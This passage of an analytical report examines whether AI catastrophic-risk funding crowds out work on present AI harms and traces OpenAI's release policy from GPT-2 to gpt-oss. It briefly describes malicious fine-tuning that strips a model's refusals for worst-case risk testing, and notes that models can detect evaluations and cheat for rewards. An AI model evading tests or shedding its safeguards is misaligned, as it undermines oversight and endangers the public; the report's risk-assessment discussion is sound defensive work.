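- the humanities and culture, including the protection of artists' work from theft
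- labour and the economy, with the aim that AI should help workers and not replace them
- security, which covers everything from driverless cars to automated decisions about loans

Each Humanity AI member must make grants in at least one of five areas, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025). A member could therefore meet its commitment entirely through grants to artists. The five areas cover more than AI safety in the usual sense, and none is specifically about catastrophic risk.

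Only part of the money passes through a shared fund, which Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors manages. The fund announced its first grants in May 2026. Ford Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* lists ten organisations that received $500,000 each. They include the Pulitzer Center, which trains journalists to report on AI, and the Center for Democracy and Technology, which campaigns for civil rights online. Another $3 million went to AI Civics, a project led by the research group Data & Society. The project will begin with discussions in public libraries about how communities could influence the use of AI.

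Two of the ten are well known for their criticism of the AI industry. The AI Now Institute, which Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker founded in 2017, studies the power of technology companies and proposes policies to limit it. Its grant funds policy research on how AI affects labour, the climate and government. Timnit Gebru founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) in 2021 after leaving Google. DAIR works with communities that AI affects and treats their members as researchers, not only as subjects. Its grant is for connecting researchers who work this way. One of DAIR's first projects used satellite images to study how apartheid still shapes South African townships.

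All ten grants together come to $5 million, about 3% of what Coefficient Giving gave Resolution.

Humanity AI will give its next $10 million only to community-led projects in education, labour and the arts. Its *Open Call for Proposals* (2026), which opened in September, offers $75,000 to $1 million per project and excludes work that is mainly research. A union could apply for money to audit the software that monitors its members, but a university team that wanted to test every leading model for racial bias probably could not, unless the people affected were running the project. The competition is therefore a poor substitute for the work that the UK AI Security Institute dropped.

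### One dollar against eighteen

The private funders on Manifund's list, who give mainly for catastrophic risk, expect to spend about $1.85 billion in 2026, more than 18 times Humanity AI's yearly average. In 2025 they gave less than six times that average.

Both ratios are rough, partly because much of the $1.85 billion is a forecast. The $100 million is a pledge divided by five, not a budget. By September 2026 the shared fund had announced only $18 million, including $10 million it had not yet awarded. The rest of the pledge depends on grants that members make separately, some of which they might have made anyway.

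The two totals also cover different kinds of work. Humanity AI's total includes grants to protect musicians from copying, which few people would call AI safety. It leaves out most of what society spends on present harms, such as university research on fairness, the regulators who enforce equality and privacy law, and the company staff who remove illegal images. The catastrophic-risk total has similar gaps. The comparison shows that one group of donors gives far more than another, but it is much weaker evidence of how much work each problem gets.

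The Ford Foundation alone has an endowment of $16 billion, 160 times Humanity AI's average yearly commitment, so the ratio does not show that the coalition's members have run out of money. If these foundations spend too little on AI, the main reason is that they have chosen to spend more on other things.

### The distraction argument

Crawford, then also a researcher at Microsoft, was making the argument by 2016. Baum (2016) quotes her calling superintelligence "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". The argument became much more common in 2023, after hundreds of scientists and company leaders signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Gebru questioned why people who had invested heavily in AI were now warning about it. An editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday.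 Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, argued that calling hypothetical harms more important shifts resources and legislators' attention.

The argument holds even if people can worry about more than one thing, because parliaments pass few laws about AI and regulators have few staff who understand it. When causes compete for those places, extinction has an unfair advantage, because no number of wrongly refused loans can outweigh the death of everyone. The subject also affects who gets consulted. A government worried about superintelligence will consult the engineers who might build it, while one worried about welfare fraud software might consult the people accused of fraud. Company leaders can then appear responsible by warning about future products while facing less pressure over the ones they sell. The people who lose out are often poor or belong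 to minorities, and they have to wait until richer people feel safe. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) calls this "deferred justice".

Some events fit this account. At the British AI safety summit in 2023, three of the four sessions on risks dealt with subjects related to extinction, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The institute Britain founded that year later stopped working on bias and expanded its work on loss of control.

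In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) examine the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. Such talk is supposed to have four effects: it increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. For each effect, they ask whether it occurs, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. They conclude that the argument is largely unsupported. Uuk has an interest in that conclusion because he works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about extinction risk.

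Their reply about investment is convincing. The release of ChatGPT explains both the rush of money into AI and the rise in worry about it, so neither has to have caused the other. They also point out that tobacco and oil executives dominated policy debates about their products without exaggerating the dangers, which they usually played down.

The reply about politicians is weaker. Swoboda and colleagues note that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, and that President Biden's order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. These examples show that present harms still got attention, but not that they got as much as they would have if nobody had mentioned extinction, which is what the argument is about.

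Later events in the United States suggest a different cause. President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, and his administration turned against work on diversity and misinformation because it was hostile to those subjects, not because it wanted to prevent extinction.

Swoboda and colleagues accept that real trade-offs can exist. For example, removing biased or abusive text from training data might do a lot for fairness but very little to prevent loss of control, so a team with time for only one project has to choose between the two goals.

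### The opposite complaint

People who put catastrophe first can similarly complain that present harms draw researchers away from catastrophic risk. If AI has a 0.1% chance of killing all eight billion people, that is eight million deaths on average, far more than anyone attributes to biased software. On this view, every capable researcher who spends a career on hiring tools could have worked on a more important problem. *Big bang, low bar* disputes the *Nature* editorial on the grounds that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

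The calculation depends on guesses about the probability of catastrophe and how far a given project would reduce it. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng once compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars, because he did not see how anyone could work on it productively so early. That objection was reasonable in 2015 but is much weaker now that researchers have highly capable models to test.

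However, the complaint that catastrophic risk is neglected has also weakened, because philanthropists now give far more to work on it than Humanity AI plans to give to everything on its list. Catastrophic risk may still be neglected compared with what companies spend on making AI more powerful, but work on present harms is not the reason.

Much of the disagreement is about how likely the catastrophe is. Someone who believed in a 10% chance of extinction within ten years would be unlikely to call it a distraction, whatever their politics. But part of the disagreement is moral. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) point out in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* that a person who thinks society owes most to its worst-off members may choose to work on injustice however likely the catastrophe is.

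### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller looked for the divide in academic research. They collected 102,329 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at twelve conferences, including the main ones for machine learning and three devoted to ethics or security. They kept the papers that matched at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, and then used a language model to discard those whose main subject was something else. That left 6,442. Each paper got a score:

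safety terms matched / (safety terms matched + ethics terms matched)

A paper with a score of 1 counted as safety, one with a score of 0 as ethics, and anything in between as mixed. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. Roytburg and Miller scored authors in the same way, using all their papers, then examined co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between people in the same camp. If people in two groups of similar size chose co-authors at random, the figure would be about 50%.

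The trouble is that 2,328 of those authors, or 51%, had mixed records, and Roytburg and Miller do not explain how the 83.1% treats them. It is possible to work this out from their other results. They report that 73.5% of safety authors' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics authors' collaborations were with their own side. So for every collaboration between the camps, there were 0.735/0.265 = 2.77 within safety and 0.682/0.318 = 2.14 within ethics. Together these give

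(2.77 + 2.14) / (2.77 + 2.14 + 1) = 83.1%

The figures fit exactly with only two groups, so the mixed authors must have been either dropped or counted in one of them.

The calculation must put people who have worked on both safety and ethics into one camp or the other, presumably the one their papers lean towards. If it left them out, only people who had worked exclusively on one subject would remain. Anyone who co-wrote a paper with a safety-only author has written at least one safety paper, so there would be no collaborations between the camps and the result would be 100%. The 83.1% therefore doesn't support Roytburg and Miller's statement that four in five collaborations are between people who work exclusively on one subject.

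Another reason to expect a high figure is that co-authors share the score of every paper they write together, which makes them look alike even if they chose each other because they worked in the same building. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but that doesn't account for this effect, because shuffled labels no longer come from shared papers.

The labels are crude, because the safety terms include robustness, interpretability, "testing" and "validation". A study on making an image classifier cope with blurred photographs could count as safety although it has nothing to do with extinction, and a paper on biased hiring could be labelled mixed because it mentions validation. The language model removed irrelevant papers but did not correct the scores of the rest.

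Two of the other results also look less dramatic when examined closely. Chains of at most five co-authorship links connect 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, 23.6% of pairs of safety authors and 15.0% of pairs of ethics authors. By this measure, ethics researchers are slightly further from each other than from safety researchers. Roytburg and Miller also warn that contact depends on a few well-connected people, since the top 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the camps. But the same 1% lie on 52.9% when the labels are shuffled, so most of that concentration comes from the way scientists collaborate in general.

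Still, few papers deal with both subjects, and people tend to write with others who share their interests. That matters for cooperation but is little evidence about funding. If anything, two communities with separate conferences and donors should compete less for the same grants.

### Extinction headlines and public concern

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the argument on the public in three online experiments in 2024, with a total of 10,800 people. The first, in February, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

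Participants read five headlines with short introductions. Depending on their group, all five were about AI as a threat to humanity, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in subject but not in tone. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

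The table gives the average effect of reading the extinction headlines, compared with reading nothing. A dash means Hoes and Gilardi report no such result.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | – | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | – | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
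| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance and corrected for the fact that some would look true by luck. After the correction, only three effects in the table are statistically significant: both increases in the top row and the 0.18 below them. The extinction headlines made people more worried about extinction and, in one study, slightly more worried about immediate harms. In the third study, every group rated AI as more capable of immediate harm than of existential harm, and immediate harm as more likely.

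Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 supports the distraction argument, and it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.051). It did not recur in the larger third study. The figures from that study imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a fall as large as Study 2's is unlikely.

This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make ordinary people stop caring about bias or misinformation. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* treats it as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true", which goes too far. Participants could rate both dangers nine out of ten, but a legislator with time for only one bill has to choose between them. Asking participants to divide $100 between the two problems would have been a closer test of what critics fear. The experiments also measured how a few minutes' reading affected the public, while critics mostly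 worry about years of lobbying aimed at officials and donors.

### What safety papers are about

In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) disagree with the distraction argument's treatment of AI safety as a field about extinction. They searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work for papers on AI or machine learning that also used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following references from eleven influential works, then read the candidates and kept 383.

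Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh sorted these papers by the risk each one addresses. The largest of the eight groups, on noise and outliers, covered systems that fail when their data are mislabelled, corrupted or unusual. The second largest, on lack of monitoring, included research on making models' decisions understandable. The smallest, "undesirable behavior", contained the papers on superintelligent AI, as well as papers on systems that rewrite their own code or cheat to get rewards. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older engineering tradition that made aircraft and medicines safer, and that presenting it as a field about extinction drives away people who could contribute.

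Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's method partly determines this result. A search for "robust" will find a lot of ordinary engineering. They left out online forums and most unreviewed papers, where researchers worried about catastrophe publish much of their work. The search ended on 1 November 2023, before most of the growth in funding. They acknowledge these limits. The review shows that many academics who work on safety are not thinking about extinction, but it can't show what donors are funding in 2026.

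Some research could reduce both present harms and catastrophic risk, which weakens one version of the argument that catastrophic risk is a distraction. A method for detecting when a model's answer is uncertain could prevent a wrong diagnosis today and might help people supervise a much more powerful system later. Money for that research could therefore help with present harms, whatever the donor's purpose.

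### Does a dollar for one cause come out of the other?

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh counted subjects, Roytburg and Miller counted co-authors, and Hoes and Gilardi measured opinions. None of them measured budgets. To see what a proper test would have to find, let *c* be the amount that work on present harms loses for every dollar given to catastrophic risk:

money lost = *c* × money for catastrophic risk

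If *c* is 1, every dollar spent on catastrophic risk is taken from work on present harms. If *c* is 0, there is no effect, and if it is negative, each cause attracts money to the other. Because the catastrophic-risk total is so large, even a small *c* would matter. At 0.05, spending of $1.85 billion would take about $93 million a year from work on present harms, almost as much as Humanity AI's average commitment. Critics could therefore be right that the loss is serious even if most catastrophic-risk money displaces nothing.

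Public grants show no sign that work on present harms lost much funding. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million over three years. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, it gave DAIR $1.1 million over two years, which raised its yearly support from about $333,000 to $550,000. Its yearly support for the Algorithmic Justice League rose from about $114,000 under a 2021 grant to $443,000 under an August 2023 grant. In November 2023, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Humanity AI followed in 2025, while money for catastrophic risk was growing quickly.

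This evidence has the same gap as the examples from politics. Both causes could grow because AI was in the news, even if one grew less than it would have without the other. The Ford Foundation is also among the funders least likely to lose interest in discrimination.

The donors' histories are more informative. Most of the money for catastrophic risk comes from people influenced by effective altruism, who in 2019 still gave much more to global health than to AI. If those donors had never heard of extinction risk, they would probably have funded more malaria nets, and few would have funded AI Now. Most members of Humanity AI come from a different philanthropic tradition and have long funded civil rights, education and the arts. For private donors, *c* is probably small, though nobody can say whether it is below 0.05.

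A direct trade-off is more likely where one budget covers both causes. The OpenAI Foundation's resilience programme has to divide its money between engineered pandemics and the effects of chatbots on children. Ministers had to decide what the UK AI Security Institute's staff would work on. Researchers are also harder to share than money, since each can only do one job at a time. Many authors in Roytburg and Miller's data have worked on both subjects, which suggests that researchers move between them, so high salaries at groups working on catastrophic risk could attract some who would otherwise study fairness.

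A sudden change in one kind of funding would be a better test. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, for example, work on catastrophic risk lost one of its largest donors. If *c* were large, groups working on present harms should have found it easier to raise money or hire over the next year or two. Their accounts and job advertisements might show whether they did.

### Proposals for shared work

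Several researchers think the two sides should cooperate whether or not they compete. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, call the split a mistake because the problems are connected and people who work on one have good reasons to care about the other.

Prunkl and Whittlestone try to replace the labels "near-term" and "long-term", which they argue mix up four separate questions: how advanced the AI is, how far ahead its effects lie, how certain those effects are, and how extreme they are. Each is a matter of degree. For example, software that refuses loans to people in certain districts is existing technology, but the inequality it causes could last for generations. They chart research by the first two questions and put AI Now's work in the corner for current systems and immediate effects. They place their own in a less crowded area, the later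 consequences of systems that exist now or soon will. They ask researchers to state which of the four questions they mean and what they assume about the speed of progress, so that people can debate those assumptions instead of which camp is more serious.

This would help with misunderstandings, but it doesn't tell a donor how to divide a budget. *Bridging the gap* borrows a more practical idea from law, the incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on a policy without agreeing on the reasons for it. A law requiring AI companies to give outside testers access before a release would be a good candidate. One tester could check a model for discrimination and another could check whether it would help someone with biological weapons, and neither would have to accept the other's priorities.

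Roytburg and Miller suggest joint tests, such as one that a model passes only if it treats groups of people equally and resists attempts to get around its safeguards. They also want auditors to use interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to find out where its biases come from. Both ideas seem useful, but a single pass mark for the joint test could hide which of the two problems a model has, so testers should publish the results separately.

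Some organisations already work together in the Pro-Human AI Coalition, which has more than 50 members and wants AI to be "safe, democratized, and fair". Its co-founders include Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute and Frank McCourt of Project Liberty, which campaigns for people to control their own data. Its plans include coordinating policy across countries and designing AI systems that are safe, open and fair.

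Those last three aims can conflict. In its open call, Humanity AI gives priority to projects that use open-weight or open-source models where AI is central to the work, and it wants communities to shape and control the technology. A group that runs an open model on its own computers doesn't depend on a company that could raise the price or withdraw the product. But that independence also worries people who fear catastrophic misuse, because nobody can take the model back from a terrorist who has a copy.

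## OpenAI's model releases: from GPT-2 to gpt-oss

OpenAI has faced the conflict between openness and safety since December 2015, when its founders promised to spread the benefits of AI widely. It has since published some models, delayed others and sold access to most. Safety and commercial interest can each explain nearly all of these decisions.

### The promise of 2015

OpenAI's original purpose was to benefit society by making its findings public and royalty-free, according to The Fletcher School at Tufts University. But from the start, its founders wanted AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" (quoted in *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*, MIT Technology Review, 2015), which left them to decide what was safe.

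Elon Musk argued that if everyone has the powers of AI, no small group can use them to dominate the rest, as quoted in the Kurzweil Library's *Musk, others commit $1 billion to non-profit AI research company*. In a blog post that month, *Should AI Be Open?*, Scott Alexander objected that this argument fails if safe AI is harder to build than unsafe AI, because publishing everything would then help whoever had the most computers and the fewest scruples.

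In January 2016, within a month of OpenAI's launch, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, discussed Alexander's safety argument in an email to Musk and other founders. He wrote that it would make sense to become less open as OpenAI got closer to building AI. In his view, everyone should benefit from the result, but it was "totally OK to not share the science". He still favoured sharing everything in the short term, partly because it helped OpenAI compete for recruits. OpenAI published the email in 2024, during its dispute with Musk.

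In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished between openness about a developer's source code, science, safety techniques, goals and capabilities. He expected more openness to do good in the short term. In the long term, he still favoured sharing safety techniques and goals, but worried that sharing code and science would help rivals catch up with the leading developer.

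A leading developer that is 12 months ahead and needs six months for safety work can do the work and still finish first. If openness cuts its lead to three months, it has to skip some of the work or lose the race. Bostrom added that whether openness is desirable may depend on whose welfare counts, since people alive today have more to gain from AI arriving soon than future generations do.

AI safety researchers disagreed about openness. In *Clopen AI* (2016), Viktoriya Krakovna described a justified fear that a few people would control the most powerful AI and choose its values. Others were more afraid of what people might do with a dangerous system that anyone could copy.

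### The 2018 Charter

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it was publishing most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". It also expected sharing safety, policy and standards research to become more important.

The Charter gave no test for deciding when a result was too dangerous to publish, and named nobody outside OpenAI who could check its decisions. It also said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI to influence AI's effects. That need would give OpenAI a reason to keep its methods from competitors, but the clause about publishing mentioned only safety and security.

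### GPT-2

Ten months later, OpenAI held back a major model for the first time. GPT-2 was a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text, and it could continue almost any passage fairly fluently. ADTmag's *OpenAI Releases Update of GPT-2 Unsupervised Language Model* (2019) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it would not release the trained model because of "concerns about malicious applications". OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce fake news, spam and disinformation.

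In February 2019, OpenAI published only the smallest of four versions of GPT-2. It released the other three over the next nine months. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility score (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | – |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
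| November | 1,558 million | 6.91 |

OpenAI called this a staged release. Larger models generally write better, so it used the time between versions to study the risks of the smaller ones, as VentureBeat reported. It also shared the models privately with research partners. In August OpenAI said it planned to publish the largest version within a few months, unless a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version led it to reconsider.

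When OpenAI published the full GPT-2 model in November, it pointed out that this model scored only 0.19 higher than one already public. That comparison is sensible but covers only the last step. The increase from the May version was 0.84, more than four times as much.

Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 (train it further on their own material) to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector identified about 95% of the largest model's text, but OpenAI did not consider that accurate enough to rely on alone. Still, OpenAI had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far", according to The Verge's *OpenAI has published the text-generating AI it said was too dangerous* (2019).

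Many machine-learning researchers thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, accused it of spreading fear while making its results harder to reproduce. In August 2019, while OpenAI was still withholding the largest version, two recent graduates, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own replication of it. They estimated that training it cost about $50,000 in computing.

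OpenAI's warning about GPT-2 looks exaggerated as a forecast. The lack of known misuse is fairly good evidence of this, since smaller versions that were nearly as convincing had been available for months. But OpenAI also wanted to practise before models became more dangerous, and its report *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* recommended ways for developers to coordinate. Practice is most useful when a mistake would do little harm, and researchers had to wait only a few months, though the episode also gave people a reason to doubt the next warning.

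### Selling access

In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters, over a hundred times as many as GPT-2. The weights stay on computers that OpenAI controls. Customers send in text and receive the model's reply, so OpenAI can look for misuse, ban a customer or change the model at any time.

OpenAI gave three reasons in its announcement for not publishing GPT-3's weights. Selling access would help pay for its research, including work on safety. The model was too large and expensive for most small organisations to run themselves. OpenAI could also respond to misuse more easily if it controlled access, which mattered because nobody could predict everything people would do with the model.

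These reasons are all plausible, but only the last is about safety. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches Its First 'Open' AI Models Since 2019* gives the commercial reason more bluntly, saying that closed models let OpenAI charge for access and make deals with businesses. Investors in OpenAI's new for-profit arm also expected a return.

OpenAI became more secretive with GPT-4 in March 2023. The GPT-4 technical report left out the model's size, training data and methods, citing both "the competitive landscape" and safety. Sutskever told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, though he expected safety to matter more later. He said OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in its early years.

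OpenAI never completely stopped publishing model weights. In 2022 it released Whisper, a widely used speech recognition model that is free to download. Whisper did not compete with OpenAI's main product and posed no obvious risk of catastrophe, so its release does not show whether OpenAI withheld other models' weights for commercial or safety reasons.

### Why outsiders cannot tell the motives apart

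When OpenAI withholds a model, outsiders can tell almost nothing about whether it was more worried about misuse or competitors, because either worry would lead a company to keep its best model private. OpenAI could settle some doubts by publishing its risk assessments in full, but these may contain dangerous details or trade secrets, and outsiders would again have to trust its judgement about which details are dangerous and which are only commercially sensitive.

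Miles Brundage, who advised OpenAI on its readiness for advanced AI, resigned in 2024 and wrote that private and public interests diverge at AI companies in general. He added that companies find it hard to make believable promises about safety or prove that they have kept them, which encourages them to cut corners (Fortune, 2024).

The better evidence comes from cases where commercial interest and fear of misuse would lead to different decisions. OpenAI never sold access to GPT-2, so withholding it brought in little money directly, although the publicity may have helped. GPT-3 suggests a more commercial motive. OpenAI does not seem to have published its weights, and fear of misuse can no longer be the main reason, because anyone can now download far more capable models and publishing GPT-3 would hardly increase the danger. There are other possible reasons to withhold an old model, such as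 the risk of copyright claims over its training data and the work of preparing a release.

### The return to open weights

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that performed nearly as well as the best closed ones. When asked soon afterwards whether OpenAI would publish weights again, Sam Altman said the company had been "on the wrong side of history", in an answer that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. Altman added that some colleagues disagreed and that the issue was not OpenAI's highest priority.

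By April, OpenAI planned to release an open model. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, said that startups and developers wanted models they could adapt to special tasks or run on their own computers with full control of their data (Willison (2025)). Businesses had also begun to adopt Alibaba's open Qwen models, and Semafor reported that many businesses used free models for simple tasks and paid companies like OpenAI for harder ones. A free model could help OpenAI keep some of those customers.

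In July 2025 Altman delayed the release of gpt-oss for more safety tests. OpenAI published the two text-only models on 5 August under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them.

| | gpt-oss-120b | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 117 billion | 21 billion |
| Parameters active for each piece of text | 5.1 billion | 3.6 billion |
| Suitable hardware | One high-end data centre chip | A device with 16 GB of memory |

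Each gpt-oss model uses only a small part of its network at a time, so it needs much less computation to run. OpenAI trained the models with techniques similar to those it used for o4-mini, one of its paid models.

In *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), OpenAI said it wanted advanced AI to be available to the many and not only a few. It also connected the gpt-oss release to its programme for helping allied countries build AI infrastructure based on democratic values. These public reasons fit well with its commercial ones, since a government that adopts gpt-oss instead of Qwen may later buy OpenAI's other products.

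The release fell well short of the openness of 2015. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI kept its training data and the methods behind its most advanced models secret. Such secrecy is normal for the industry. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the 16 notable open releases it examined described their training data as fully as the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

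### Estimating the worst case

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release, so OpenAI tested both how the larger gpt-oss model originally behaved and what it might do after an attacker modified it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes the method, called malicious fine-tuning.

OpenAI's researchers tested what a skilled attacker with plenty of computing power could do with the model. They trained it to stop refusing harmful requests and to become as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, and gave it tools to help. They then compared the results with two standards.

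A model reaches the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, if it could significantly increase existing ways of causing severe harm. A modified version of gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below High.

OpenAI also compared the modified gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, open models from Chinese developers that people could already download. On most tests, at least one of them came close to the modified gpt-oss. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological capabilities available in open models but would not substantially advance them.

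The Chinese models were not maliciously fine-tuned for these tests. An attacker could probably have improved them too, so if the modified gpt-oss was only slightly ahead, its lead over similarly modified rivals was probably smaller still.

Outside experts also reviewed the method, as heise online's *OpenAI publishes new open models* reported. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the experts made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 they marked as most urgent. It added training data, replaced an outdated test, tried stronger supporting software for the model and explained its assumptions about attackers more clearly. The reviewers improved the estimate, but OpenAI made the final decision.

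This was a serious effort, and stronger than anything OpenAI did for GPT-2, but it can only describe what attackers could do with 2025 methods. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) warns that further training after release can weaken a model's protections, and that models can increasingly detect when they are being tested. It proposes predefined events that would trigger a new assessment, which could warn defenders and inform the next release.

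The worst-case estimate also focused on catastrophic risk, so it would not show how much a modified gpt-oss might help someone commit ordinary fraud, where the harm comes from many small crimes.

### Releases since gpt-oss

OpenAI's later open-weight models have narrower uses. In October 2025 it published gpt-oss-safeguard, two versions of gpt-oss that sort text according to a safety policy the user writes. In December it released a small research model built to make the workings of neural networks easier to study. On 22 April 2026 it released Privacy Filter, which finds and removes personal details such as names and bank account numbers (Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026)).

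These tools could help other developers make their products safer, and they pose little threat to OpenAI's sales. OpenAI seems not to have released a general-purpose successor to gpt-oss. Its list of releases has nine entries from 9 July to 4 November 2026, and none is described as open-weight.

OpenAI's public position has changed more than its practice. In July 2026, American officials were considering a ban on companies using Chinese open-weight models. OpenAI's Greg Brockman told reporters that "having more models is a good thing" but did not directly oppose a ban (Fortune, 2026). The next day, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and 22 others published a letter defending open weights. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not sign it (Constantin, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*).

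OpenAI then signed the letter, which argues that closed models are not automatically safe, because attackers can break into them and customers can misuse them. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) lists OpenAI as a later signatory among 235 companies. Signing required little of OpenAI, so releasing another open-weight model like gpt-oss would have been much better evidence of a change in policy.

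### Added risk against added benefit

OpenAI's comparison with DeepSeek and Qwen is an assessment of marginal risk, the danger a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found high-level agreement that people should judge openness by marginal risk. A developer can weigh that added danger against the release's benefits to others.

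| | What counts as an addition | gpt-oss in August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Harm that people could not do as easily with models already public | Perhaps slightly more help with biology |
| Research | Experiments that require a model's weights | A strong American model to study, without its training data |
| Competition | Lower prices and less dependence on one supplier | A free alternative to Chinese models |
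| Access | Use by people who cannot pay a company or send it their data | A smaller version that runs on a good laptop |

Open weights let safety researchers examine and alter a model, as the nonprofit EleutherAI has long argued. Access can also matter a great deal to small groups. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who use a small model on a phone to diagnose disease in cassava leaves without a signal.

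However, this comparison reduces the estimated benefits as well as the risks. If Qwen can already do what gpt-oss does, gpt-oss adds little for criminals, but also little for researchers and small businesses. It differed mainly in coming from an American company and running on unusually modest hardware. A developer will almost always decide to publish if it compares its model with existing ones when estimating the harm, but with no model at all when advertising the benefits.

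### Why the test gets easier to pass

Suppose a model would cause extra harm *h* each month, and other developers would publish an equally capable one *t* months later. The harm due to this particular release is then roughly

added harm = *h* × *t*

If nobody else were likely to publish such a model for two years, *t* would be 24. If rivals were four months behind, *t* would be 4, and releasing the same model would add only a sixth as much harm. Once an equal model is public, *t* and the added harm are both zero, however dangerous the two models are.

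Mozilla estimated that open models were about four months behind closed ones by September 2026. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) reports that most of the capable open models were Chinese. OpenAI therefore can't keep *t* high by itself. The best argument for the test is that if OpenAI refuses to publish a model that others are about to match, it gives up the benefits and prevents very little harm.

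Critics reply that every developer can use the same argument. Each release also becomes part of the comparison for the next one. If each new model is 5% more dangerous than the best one already public, then after 15 releases the danger has more than doubled:

1.05¹⁵ = 2.08

Each developer in turn could truthfully say that it had added only 5%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) likewise warns that small increases can add up to a substantial one. OpenAI's comparison of the last two versions of GPT-2 shows the problem on a small scale.

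Comparing an open model with closed ones, as OpenAI did with o3, can make the added risk look smaller than it is. A closed model may be just as capable, but its owner can watch for suspicious requests and block them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is still unclear how much extra risk open models pose compared with closed ones, or how well their safeguards will work.

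A fixed limit prevents the gradual increase, because a model above it fails no matter what others have published. Dario Amodei seems to favour something like this. In *Our position on open-weights models* (2026), he calls open models a public good if they lack dangerous capabilities. His company, Anthropic, sells only closed models, so the position suits its business, but that doesn't make it wrong.

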